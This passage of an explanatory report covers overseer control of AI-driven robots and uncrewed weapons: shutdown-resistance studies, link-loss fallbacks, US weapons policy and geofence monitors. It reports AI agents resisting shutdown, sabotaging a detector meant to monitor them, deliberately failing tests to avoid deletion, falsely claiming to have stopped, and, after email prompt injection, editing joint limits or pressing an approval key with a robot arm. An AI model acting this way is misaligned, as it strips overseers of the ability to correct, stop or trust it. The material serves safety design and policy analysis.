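| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

When models had no way to check who sent a request, those that stopped most reliably for their operator also tended to stop for an impostor. The same problem affects robots. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attack that paralyses a robot by exploiting its tendency to follow safety instructions, without overloading its computer.

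Signatures work for orders sent by radio, but a cleaner who shouts "stop" at a patrol robot has no key to sign with, and the robot should stop anyway. A slow indoor robot that obeys a false stop usually loses a few minutes, while one that ignores a real stop could injure someone. Its designers could therefore reasonably accept unsigned orders to stop and require signatures for everything else. The choice is harder for a machine that is dangerous when it stops, such as a drone in flight.

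Doubt about the sender was the most common reason models gave for continuing with command-line tasks, at 39% of non-compliant responses. In other responses, models put the task first or said they had nearly finished. When a budget warning included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developer sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine.

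An operator would often have had no warning that the model was continuing. In 77% of non-compliant responses in the runs without a signature check, the model kept working and recorded no refusal or delay.

These tests are more realistic than the server-room story. AI judges rated the developer sessions 79% likely to be evaluations, on average, about the same as the 81% they gave to transcripts of real use. But *ShutdownMod* only measures what a model does after receiving a stop request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The researchers also blocked the commands that models issued after the request, so they could see whether a model decided to continue but not what would have happened next.

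### What makes resistance more likely

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of resistance than Biyani and colleagues did, partly because its scenarios gave models more reason to resist and more ways to do it. In each scenario, a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own mistake. The agent learns what it will lose as a result, and the person then leaves the choice to the agent. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

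Zhang and colleagues' definition of *self-preservation* includes an agent that protests and then complies. In 70% of these cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the outcome that the person needed never happened. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a self-preservation rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision. If a robot is about to move near someone, though, its operator may want it to ask again. Gemini 3.1 Pro's similar rate is more worrying, because it acted covertly in 55% of its cases and directly intervened in 46%.

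The severity of the consequence made the most difference. In 12 matched scenarios, agents blocked the outcome to preserve themselves in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction. Someone who presses a robot's stop button usually wants to pause the robot, not delete the model controlling it. An operator can therefore avoid some of the pressure in these scenarios by making clear that the stop is temporary.

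Unclear instructions alone don't easily explain some results. When agents labelled data for training a deception detector, they mislabelled deceptive examples in 21% of episodes if the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% if it would monitor another agent or a human employee. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. The task was the same in each comparison, so the consequence for the agent probably influenced its behaviour.

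Agents also resisted for reasons unrelated to their own survival. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A hospital robot carrying urgently needed medicine might similarly resist being stopped in order to protect the patient, and reassuring the robot about its own future would do little to prevent this.

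Zhang and colleagues also compared changes that required the agent to act with changes that would happen unless the agent interfered. Self-preservation occurred in 30% of episodes in the first group and 35% in the second. It blocked the change in 82% of those cases in the first group, often because the agent agreed to take a step and then never took it, but in fewer than half in the second. A stop mechanism should therefore not depend on the model to carry out the stop. A robot that halts whenever its all-clear signal ends meets this requirement, provided the model cannot alter the receiver or the motor controls.

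Asking the robot whether it has stopped is also unreliable. Agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of self-preservation cases. In 35%, the agent promised to take a step but never did, and in another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken one. The operator of a physical robot can, however, see whether it is still moving.

One limit of the experiment is that a single older model, GPT-4.1-mini, played every person and produced every tool result. Another is that the person in the matched scenarios stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real operator would probably notice a delay and ask again. Some models also recognised the scenarios as tests, but telling agents outright that they were being evaluated only reduced the rate from 68% to 60%, so awareness of the test is unlikely to be the main cause.

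### Coding agents with robot arms

AI models can operate a robot without special training on robot movements. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, as controllers of a robot arm. Each agent saw the workspace through a camera and wrote code to move the arm. They gave three OpenAI models 36 tasks that could lead to injury, damage, prohibited images or a compromised computer. In some tasks the user was malicious, in some the user had not noticed a danger, and in others an outsider had hidden instructions, for example in an email.

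None of the models declined a task or asked for confirmation before causing harm. Between 72% and 94% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. For GPT-6-Astra, the rate rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. This is a difference of about seven tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but more reasoning did not make the model more cautious.

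Sun and Zhang then ran five tasks on a physical arm, once each, with GPT-6-Astra. All five ended in the harmful outcome. In one task, the arm rubbed an exposed memory module with a wet tissue, and in another it poured water over one, although the module was clearly visible to the camera beforehand. These failures can therefore happen on real hardware, but five single runs are too few to estimate how often.

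The tasks did not include a shutdown or an overseer whom the arm had reason to avoid. They are still relevant to the control link, because an outsider's email could lead an agent to change the file that limits how far one of the arm's joints can turn. The change in this case reduced the arm's movement, but an agent with the same access could presumably set a limit too wide, which would extend the arm's reach towards someone who believed they were at a safe distance.

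In another task, an attacker's email led the agent to use the robot arm to press a key on a physical keyboard, approving the installation of malicious software. The software around the agent would normally have required a person to confirm the installation. A machine that needs its overseer's permission gains by faking that approval, and a robot arm that can reach the overseer's keyboard can do so physically. The agent was following the attacker's instruction, and nothing suggests that it was trying to escape supervision. But the result shows that a confirmation key is a poor safeguard if the robot can press it.

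### From a chat window to a machine near people

The robot dog, robot arm and text experiments involve different kinds of misbehaviour, so their rates cannot be directly combined. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it tested models on the same harmful requests in text, in simulation and on a physical robot. The six models tested on the physical robot refused 72% of requests in text, but 19% when controlling a simulated arm and 18% in 612 trials on the real arm.

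Tests in simulation predicted behaviour on the real robot well, both overall and for individual models, but tests in chat did not. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every harmful request in text and none on the physical robot. It almost always obeyed verified stop requests in *ShutdownMod*, but that test was also text-based, so the result may not apply when the model controls a robot.

Models are not always less safe with a body. Two Claude models agreed to every text request from a user for one task involving a doll, but agents controlling the robot arm refused this task more often than any other. Falling refusal rates also mean that models follow orders more readily, which could include an order to stop. The danger to the overseer would then come from someone else, such as an attacker, giving the robot a harmful order.

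Shutdown resistance could transfer from text to robots differently than refusal does. Palisade's ten physical trials are the only direct evidence on this, and they do not show whether a model would use the robot's body against a person. The server-room experiment suggests that, in a story, some 2025 models could choose a person's death over their own replacement, but cancelling an alert in text does not require a model to move a limb towards someone it can see.

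Researchers could use a remotely moved dummy to test safely whether a robot would physically stop an overseer from shutting it down. The dummy would approach a stop button that cuts motor power directly, so the robot could not prevent the shutdown by editing code. The robot would have a clear path around the dummy. In half the trials, the dummy would move past the button to a door instead. If the robot got in the way only when the dummy was heading for the button, that would be good evidence of physical action directed at an overseer.

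## What a machine does when the link is lost

Hills, flat batteries, loose cables and enemy jammers can cut a control link, so designers have to decide beforehand what the machine will do when it stops receiving valid messages from its overseer. This *link-loss behaviour* begins when the overseer can no longer correct the machine. It can stop a boat before the boat reaches its crew, or fly an armed drone back to the people who launched it.

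### From the last message to the fallback

An overseer who is happy with what a machine is doing may send no orders for an hour, so a lack of orders doesn't show that the link has failed. Most designs therefore use a *heartbeat*, a short message that the control station sends automatically at a fixed interval, perhaps once a second. The patrol robot's all-clear message and the validation signal in the European Union's machinery law are both heartbeats.

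The device that sends the heartbeat determines which failures halt the patrol robot. If the router in the robot's building sent it, the robot would keep receiving heartbeats after the operator's console had frozen. If the console sends it, the robot halts when the console freezes but keeps moving if the operator faints in front of a working screen. Trains have long had a pedal or button that the driver must keep operating, and a control station could have one too.

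The machine treats the link as lost after a period of silence called the *timeout*. It may then try to reconnect by changing frequency, switching antennas or climbing above a hill. If that fails, it carries out its *fallback*, such as stopping or flying home.

The machine also needs a rule for accepting orders once the link returns. A relay may then deliver delayed messages in a burst, including an order to move forward that the operator sent before someone walked up to the machine. A stopped boat could set off as soon as its radio recovered, while a technician was leaning over the deck. Workers have died beside factory machines that seemed to be off but were only waiting for a signal. The safer rule is to discard old orders, stay in the fallback and wait for a new command from a station that can prove its identity.

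### How far a boat travels before it stops

Suppose an uncrewed boat is heading towards its crew at 15 metres per second, about 54 km/h, when the link fails. Its timeout is 5 seconds, so it covers 75 metres before it reacts. It then slows by 1 metre per second every second, which takes 15 seconds and another 112.5 metres. It comes to rest 187.5 metres from where it received its last message. For speed *v*, timeout *T* and braking *a*, the formula is:

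*distance = v × T + v² ÷ (2 × a)*

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down helps more than shortening the timeout. At full speed, the boat would need 112.5 metres to stop even if it reacted instantly, so no timeout could stop it short of a crew 80 metres ahead, the separation that the GARC's software was meant to keep off California. With a 5-second timeout, the boat would stop within about 66 metres at half speed, and within 80 metres at any speed below about 8.6 metres per second.

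A shorter timeout also causes more false alarms, in which the boat stops although the link is working. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and one in ten is lost at random. A 2-second timeout then triggers whenever two in a row are lost, while a 5-second timeout triggers only after five in a row.

| Timeout | Distance before the boat stops | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 127.5 m | About 324 an hour |
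| 2 seconds | 142.5 m | About 32 an hour |
| 3 seconds | 157.5 m | About 3 an hour |
| 5 seconds | 187.5 m | About one every 31 hours |

Cutting the timeout from 5 seconds to 2 saves 45 metres but makes false alarms a thousand times more frequent. In practice, longer timeouts would trigger more often than the table suggests, because losses tend to come in clusters. If a wave blocks a low antenna for three seconds, three heartbeats are lost together. Sending heartbeats more frequently would help with random losses but not with those caused by waves.

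False alarms can endanger people as well as waste time. When a boat stops for no obvious reason, someone may go out to check it, and in July 2025 one uncrewed boat ran over another that had stalled. Operators who are tired of needless stops may also lengthen the timeout or turn the timeout off.

A gradual response avoids some of this. The boat could ease off after one second of silence, slowing by half a metre per second every second, and brake fully only after five. It would then stop in 155.5 metres, 32 fewer than before, and most false alarms would slow it only slightly.

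### Where each fallback leaves the overseer

The best fallback depends on the machine, the surroundings and where the crew is.

| Fallback | Main danger to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Stop | The machine may stop against a person or in another machine's path, and someone has to fetch it |
| Hover or circle | It stays overhead until its fuel or battery runs low, and then needs another fallback |
| Return | It comes back, perhaps armed, to people who cannot steer it |
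| Land | It may come down on someone, or where the crew must take risks to recover it |
| Continue | Nobody can call it off, even if its route takes it towards the crew |
| Self-destruct | It may explode beside the crew if the link fails soon after launch |

Stopping works well for most ground robots and boats, but it can sometimes cause harm. In the 1984 die-casting accident, the robot stalled while pressing on its operator's chest. A robot that may be holding or pinning someone should release the pressure when its link fails.

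Returning saves an expensive aircraft and brings it to people who can repair it. But the drone might still be carrying a bomb that failed to release, and the crew can't tell it to wait. It usually heads for a stored position. If that is the launch point and the crew has since parked vehicles there, the drone will try to land among them. A ship may have sailed away from the stored position.

In a war like the one in Ukraine, a returning drone can also lead the enemy to its crew, and an enemy with a jammer could force it to return. A better return procedure sends the drone to a meeting point away from the crew, with its weapons locked, and lets it come closer only after a new order. The crew still has to collect the drone but can choose when.

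Attack drones that were never meant to return are usually designed to continue the mission when the link is lost. This design counts a lack of contact as permission to proceed, so a machine built to maximise a score could gain by cutting its own link. A fallback that ends the mission removes that incentive. Self-destruction keeps the machine out of enemy hands. Designers can make it safer by leaving the charge disarmed until the machine is well away from its crew, but the machine could still come back after arming, as a circling torpedo does.

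A drone can have different fallbacks for different stages of its flight. It might cut its motors if the link fails during launch, fly to a meeting point if it fails on the way, and finish the attack if it fails in the last few seconds. This is probably better than one rule for the whole flight, but it gives engineers more to test and the crew more to remember. A soldier who expects the drone to hover might stand in the wrong place when it lands.

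### Two aircraft that flew the wrong way

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the aircraft was programmed to return to base, but it veered northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after switching to another ground control station.

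A Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) said the helicopter had gone 23 miles in the wrong direction. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from the capital. Washington lay roughly in the direction the aircraft happened to fly, and neither account suggests that the software had selected the city as a destination.

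AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* reports that another spokesman said the automatic return "did not happen as planned". The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted how the aircraft could fly and wrote a correction. The Register adds that the software error combined with an "unfortunate user action".

The Navy also said that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. That is decent evidence about normal flying, but link-loss software runs only when the link is down, and most of those hours presumably had a working link. In this case the software failed, and operators saved the aircraft by using a spare control station. To find this sort of fault, testers have to cut the link on purpose, at many points in a flight and in combination with operator mistakes.

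On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace towards Tajikistan, so a US fighter crew shot it down over a remote area in the north. By the usual account, the missile destroyed the engine, and the drone's operators then regained the link in time to steer it into a mountain.

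The missile worked as a last resort because it didn't depend on the drone's radio or software, and using it was acceptable because hardly anybody was underneath. Shooting down a helicopter weighing more than a ton over the Maryland suburbs would have been a much harder decision.

Neither aircraft came near its operators. But the operators could not control where either one flew, so a similar fault could have sent an armed aircraft towards a crowded base.

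### Returning drones and the attack on Tower 22

A base that expects its own drones back has to distinguish them from enemy drones. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and injuring more than 40 other people. US officials initially told reporters that the drone arrived at about the same time as a returning American drone, and that the defenders might have confused the two.

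Within days, officials offered a different explanation. Preliminary findings from the military's inquiry indicated that the attacking drone had probably flown too low for the outpost to detect. If so, the defenders could not have mistaken it for another aircraft. This explanation deserves more weight than the first, which came out before investigators had had much time to examine the evidence. There was also no public sign that the American drone had lost its link, so Tower 22 is a poor example of the dangers of link-loss behaviour.

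A drone that returns after losing its link may come from an unusual direction, and its crew may be unable to tell the air defenders where it is. The defenders then risk shooting down their own drone or letting in an enemy one. A separate identification radio would help, but an enemy could track its signal. Returning drones could instead follow an agreed route and height, which requires no transmission, but an enemy who watched enough of them could copy it.

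### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed for lost links. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish an attack that its operator had ordered, but could not look for another target.

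The rule set a condition for using the ordinary approval process. Under another paragraph, three senior officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet the condition, but they had to do so before formal development and again before the weapon entered service.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the sentence about lost communications. It instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The glossary still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone deliberately built to choose new targets after losing its link would therefore have an autonomous mode, and it would need senior review unless it fell under one of the exemptions for defensive or non-lethal weapons.

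Section 3 of the 2023 text, which covers testing, does not mention lost communications. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and further tests of new operating states when the Pentagon's testing office asks for them. A link-loss mode should count as an operating state. The directive still lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. The 2012 version did too, according to a summary by the policy group FAS, yet the Pentagon evidently thought then that a separate rule was worthwhile.

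Another clause comes closer to the old rule. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. With the link down, it can only end the engagement. But the clause would not necessarily stop a drone that quickly found a new target inside the permitted area.

The 2023 directive thus drops the old rule but keeps most of its effect, leaving a gap for accidents. A drone's target-recognition software might keep running after the link fails because nobody thought to switch it off, and the drone might then attack a new target. Its design would have violated the 2012 requirement, but under the 2023 wording it could still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose targets. The general duty to minimise failures would apply, but the glossary defines this as reducing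 unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

People close to the policy do not seem to have regarded the deletion as important. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, went through the new version paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He wrote that the substance of the semi-autonomous definition had not changed and didn't comment on the missing sentence, though he had said he would cover only the most significant changes. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Perhaps the drafters thought the definition made the sentence redundant, but neither Scharre's notes nor Horowitz's remark explains why they removed it.

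Scharre points out a change in where the overseers are. The 2012 text exempted some human-supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they protected crewed bases or vehicles. He explains that the weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text extends the exemption to networked weapons located elsewhere and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The overseers of such a weapon may be out of its reach, but they can stop it only while the link works.

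A Department of Defense directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end its engagements even after a weapon failure, which a lost link can cause. A strict reader could conclude that a remote defensive gun must cease fire when its link goes down, because its operators could otherwise no longer end its engagements. The directive would be clearer if it stated this requirement explicitly.

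The directive also leaves the machine's movements largely to its designers. The old rule and its replacements cover target selection, so a drone could comply with them while flying home with a live bomb to a crew that was not expecting it. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms.

The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

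In his letter of 12 June, Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if its revision shortened testing. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for link-loss behaviour, which needs its own tests. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the current reviews handle link loss. A Senate bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. If it became law, the Pentagon would find it harder to conceal that a weapon had attacked the wrong thing after losing its link, but the reporting requirement might not cover an unarmed Fire Scout.

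### Whether jamming defeats a safe fallback

If a weapon aborts its mission whenever its link fails, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Soldiers have good reason to worry about this, since jamming is common in Ukraine. The White House memorandum similarly tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Its mention of contract clauses suggests that the drafters were thinking largely of suppliers, but read literally, the instruction also counts against any fallback that an enemy can trigger by radio.

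Suppose an enemy jams 60 attack drones on their way to targets that operators have selected, and the operators would have recalled 3 of them if they could. If the drones continue instead of aborting, the force carries out 57 attacks that it wanted and 3 that it didn't. Most commanders would accept that trade if the 3 unwanted attacks hit only empty buildings, but they might not if one hit their own infantry.

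The 2012 rule allowed a jammed weapon to continue its attack but not to choose new targets. The Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could attack without a radio signal because operators had already chosen the targets. Jamming therefore hinders a weapon under such a rule much less than the objection assumes. The rule is more limiting when targets move, since a drone that finds its target gone has to abandon the attack.

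Designers can also make the link harder to jam, with fibre-optic cable, a narrow radio beam or a second route through a satellite. Each has drawbacks, but they all let the operator keep correcting mistakes. Jamming also exposes the enemy, since forces can locate a jammer like any other transmitter.

If a weapon carries on alone after jamming cuts off its operator, no one can notice that the enemy is deceiving it. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer claimed that specialists had jammed its link to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials were sceptical, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. An enemy could use the same approach against a weapon that picks its own targets, by setting out decoys or feeding it false positions so that it searches for targets among its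 own side's forces.

The memorandum also supports the case for keeping an operator involved. It requires AI systems to be *controllable*, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A jammed weapon that continues on its own is not controllable until the jamming ends. If it stops instead, it violates the requirement that no adversary be able to disable it. Whoever rewrites the directive will have to decide which failure is worse, and the answer may not be the same everywhere.

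The objection is fairly strong for an attack drone deep in enemy territory, at least when an operator has already approved the target, because no crew is nearby and aborting may waste the whole mission. It is weak near the launch site. If an enemy jams an armed boat while it is still among its support boats, stopping it causes a delay and perhaps requires a tow, while letting it continue exposes their crews to a weapon that nobody can call off.

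## Geofences and other limits on where a machine may act

A machine that should stop near its crew but keep operating far from them needs boundaries in its software. A *geofence* is a boundary defined by coordinates. A *keep-in* geofence surrounds an area the machine must not leave, such as a test range, and a *keep-out* geofence surrounds an area it must not enter, such as a harbour or launch site. The machine stores the coordinates on board, so a geofence can still protect the crew after the control link fails.

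### Where the machine goes and where its effects land

A geofence usually limits only the machine's own position. Suppose an armed drone has to stay inside a square 10 kilometres across and carries a missile that flies 8 kilometres. From the centre of the square, it can hit a camp 3 kilometres outside without crossing the boundary. Protecting the camp requires a separate limit on where the missile may land. If the missile can miss by 20 metres and its fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres, the software should block any launch aimed at a point within 170 metres of the nearest tent.

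Unarmed machines can also cause harm beyond their fences. If a drone's motors fail while it is flying at 20 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands up to 90 metres further on. A fence at the edge of a crowd would therefore not protect the crowd. A patrol robot with a keep-out zone around the router's shelf can still catch the cable with a leg if the software checks only the position of the robot's centre.

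### Arming distances and mechanical stops

Weapons had limits of this sort long before satellite navigation. An *arming distance* is how far a weapon must travel before its explosive can go off. On many torpedoes of the Second World War, the water flowing past turned a small wheel that armed the warhead after a few hundred metres. This protected the submarine if a torpedo hit something just outside the tube. But the wheel measured how far the torpedo had run, not its distance from the submarine. *Tang*'s last torpedo circled back to the submarine in about 20 seconds. At roughly 29 knots, the usual speed for its type, it would have covered about 300 metres, which was evidently enough to arm it.

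An anti-circular-run device compares a torpedo's heading with its launch course and shuts the torpedo down if it has turned too far. The device needs a heading source separate from the one that steers the torpedo. If both rely on the same gyroscope and it drifts, the torpedo can follow the drift around in a circle while the device detects no turn.

Guns can have end-stops, which limit how far the gun can move, or a *firing cut-out*, which lets the barrel swing through a forbidden direction but interrupts the firing circuit while it points there. Warships have used cut-outs to keep gunners from hitting their own masts.

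At Lohatla, the guns stood in a line 20 metres apart. An end-stop that prevented a gun from turning more than 45 degrees to the left would have kept its line of fire at least 20 metres in front of the nearest crew and further in front of the others. Unlike the guns' computerised boundaries, it would also have worked in manual mode.

### How a machine enforces a geofence

A moving machine needs time and space to stop, so it has to react before it reaches the boundary. Several times a second, its software goes through these steps:

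1. Estimate the machine's position from satellite signals, motion sensors or cameras.
2. Predict its path over the next few seconds.
3. Add a margin for position error and for the distance it covers before stopping.
4. Override the main controller if the path plus the margin crosses the boundary.

The margin is the position error plus the stopping distance. The formula for the stopping distance is the same as for a boat that has lost its link, except that the reaction time replaces the timeout.

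A drone that flies at 20 metres per second, has a position error of 5 metres, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 65 metres to stop before a geofence. That allows 5 metres for position error, 10 for reaction and 50 for braking. At half the speed, it needs only 22.5 metres. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn away. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the turn takes about 70 metres instead of the 50 for braking, and more with a tailwind.

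A *runtime monitor*, a simple and separately checked program, carries out the override by taking over from a complex controller when the machine is about to cross a safety limit. The controller might be a neural network, which nobody can test in every situation it could meet. A monitor that compares a position with a boundary is short enough for engineers to check line by line. They must still show that the monitor will react in time and that its manoeuvre, such as braking or turning back, will work, but they don't have to prove that the neural network always flies sensibly.

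A monitor offers little protection if the main controller can change it. In Sun and Zhang's tests, an attacker's email led a coding agent to edit the file that limited one of a robot arm's joints, and a geofence in an ordinary settings file would be just as easy to alter. Designers can put the boundary and the monitor on a separate processor that has its own connection to the motors and that the main controller cannot write to. The separation matters even without an attacker if the planner maximises a score, because moving the fence would raise the score when the most valuable target lies just outside it.

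### Slowing down before the boundary

A monitor that waits until the last moment has to brake as hard as it can. Engineers can get a smoother result with a *control barrier function*. This is a quantity, *h*, that is positive inside the safe area, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a simple fence, *h* can be the distance that remains before the machine reaches it. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

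*dh/dt ≥ −α × h*

Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the machine is far inside the fence, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all once the machine reaches it. A machine that always approaches as fast as the condition permits covers the same fraction of the remaining distance each second, so it gets ever closer to the boundary without crossing it.

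Suppose a ground robot is driving along a straight road towards a fence at the 100-metre mark. At position *x*, *h* is 100 − *x*, and *dh/dt* is minus the robot's speed, −*v*. The condition becomes:

*v ≤ α × (100 − x)*

The robot's planner asks for 4 metres per second throughout, and *α* is 0.25 per second.

| Distance to the fence | Highest permitted speed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 m/s | 4 m/s |
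| 16 m | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 8 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The monitor changes nothing until the robot is 16 metres from the fence. After that, it replaces the planner's command with the nearest one that the condition permits.

The right value of *α* depends on how hard the robot can brake. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to slow at a rate of *α × v*, which is 1 metre per second every second when it starts to slow. If it can't brake any harder than that, 0.25 is the largest *α* it can follow. With an *α* of 1, the monitor would not start slowing the robot until it was 4 metres from the fence. The robot would need 8 metres to stop, so it would end up 4 metres past the fence.

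The smooth approach uses more room, since the robot starts to slow at 16 metres when full braking would need only 8. A designer with little space can define *h* as the remaining distance minus the braking distance. The condition then never requires more than full braking, so *α* can be larger and the robot can keep its speed for longer.

All of this assumes the designer's figures are right. If ice cut the braking to a quarter, the robot would slide 16 metres past the fence. A position error of 3 metres would misplace the boundary by 3 metres, unless the designer had subtracted that error from *h*.

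If the machine is already on the wrong side of the line, *h* is negative and the condition requires it to move back at some minimum speed. This is sensible for a drone that a gust has blown across, but it could be dangerous for a boat on a tow rope. Manson does not describe the mathematics behind the GARC's 80-metre rule, but if it took this form, a boat 30 metres from its towboat would have an *h* of −50, and an *α* of 0.1 would require the gap to grow by 5 metres every second. The rope would prevent that, and the boat would keep pulling. Designers need to decide what the machine does when no available command meets the condition. For a boat under tow, cutting the engine is probably the best choice.

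### When the fence is in the wrong place

A geofence is defined only by coordinates, so an error in the machine's estimate of its position shifts the whole fence. If an enemy's false satellite signals make a drone calculate that it is 300 metres west of its true position, every boundary shifts 300 metres east, and a keep-out zone meant for a friendly camp may now cover an empty field. A drone steering by camera towards an object can still correct its course as it gets closer, so it could fly accurately into the camp that its fence no longer protects.

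Jamming leaves the drone without a satellite position. Motion sensors can fill in for a while, but their error grows. If it grows by half a metre per second, the drone that needed a 65-metre margin needs 95 metres after one minute and 215 after five. The monitor can widen the margin automatically, and the drone should abandon its mission once no permitted area remains. To detect false signals, the software can compare the satellite position with motion sensor readings or stored pictures of the ground. This makes a sudden jump easy to spot, but a gradual shift by an attacker is harder to catch.

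Even if a machine knows exactly where it is, its map may be out of date. Twenty minutes after takeoff, a drone without a link still has keep-out zones based on where people were when it launched. In that time, a soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 1.8 kilometres, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second can cover 12 kilometres. To be sure of protecting soldiers on foot, each zone would need an extra 1.8 kilometres in every direction, which could cover most of the targets near a front line. The crew could send corrections over a control link, but the link might reveal their location. Without corrections, a stored map should at least have an expiry time, after which the weapon disarms itself.

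An enemy could use a list of keep-out zones to choose targets. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried unencrypted code. There is no sign that it stored friendly positions, but if a similar drone did and failed to explode, the enemy could read the coordinates of the command posts it had to avoid.

Encryption would make this harder, but storing less data is simpler. A single line on the map, with a rule that the weapon must not arm on the near side, protects everyone behind it. The line reveals little more than the rough position of the front, which the enemy already knows.

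### Areas where anything that matches may be struck

A commander can mark out an *attack area* beyond such a line. The weapon may strike anything in that area that matches its target description. Anyone inside is at risk, including soldiers from the side that launched the weapon.

Ukraine reportedly tried autonomous drone attacks in a designated area near Bakhmut about two years before New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made them public on 10 June. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered terminator drones made first killings without human control*, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to the area and then switched on what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which their software found and attacked targets. The crew had no connection to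 the drones and no video. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed", and reports that a human-piloted drone checked the result afterwards.

Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. It also reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage and that Kokhanovskyy thinks they should change. A drone maker with that view has a reason to make the test sound successful. The flight before arming is more believable than the claim that everything in the area would die, since a sensible crew would want distance between itself and an active weapon.

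The distance a drone flies before its attack mode switches on works like a torpedo's arming distance. How well it protects the crew depends on what switches the mode on. If the trigger is a timer or the distance flown, a drone that has turned back could arm above the people who launched it. If the trigger is the drone's coordinates, a false satellite signal could also arm it there. Requiring both the right coordinates and a minimum time or distance would be safer, because a single fault could not then arm the drone near its crew.

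Soldiers closer to the attack area depend mainly on their commander knowing where they are. According to SOFX, the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, when troops are advancing and the previous day's positions are least reliable. A drone flying 5 kilometres at 15 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes, long enough for someone on foot to cover 500 metres. The commander would have to clear a belt at least that wide around the area before launch and keep it clear until every drone had exploded or run out of power. A piloted drone would protect these soldiers better by checking the area before the attack than by visiting it afterwards.

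A drone that lands in the area without exploding also endangers troops who advance later. They may have to treat it like a mine, unless its designers included a timer that makes the charge safe.

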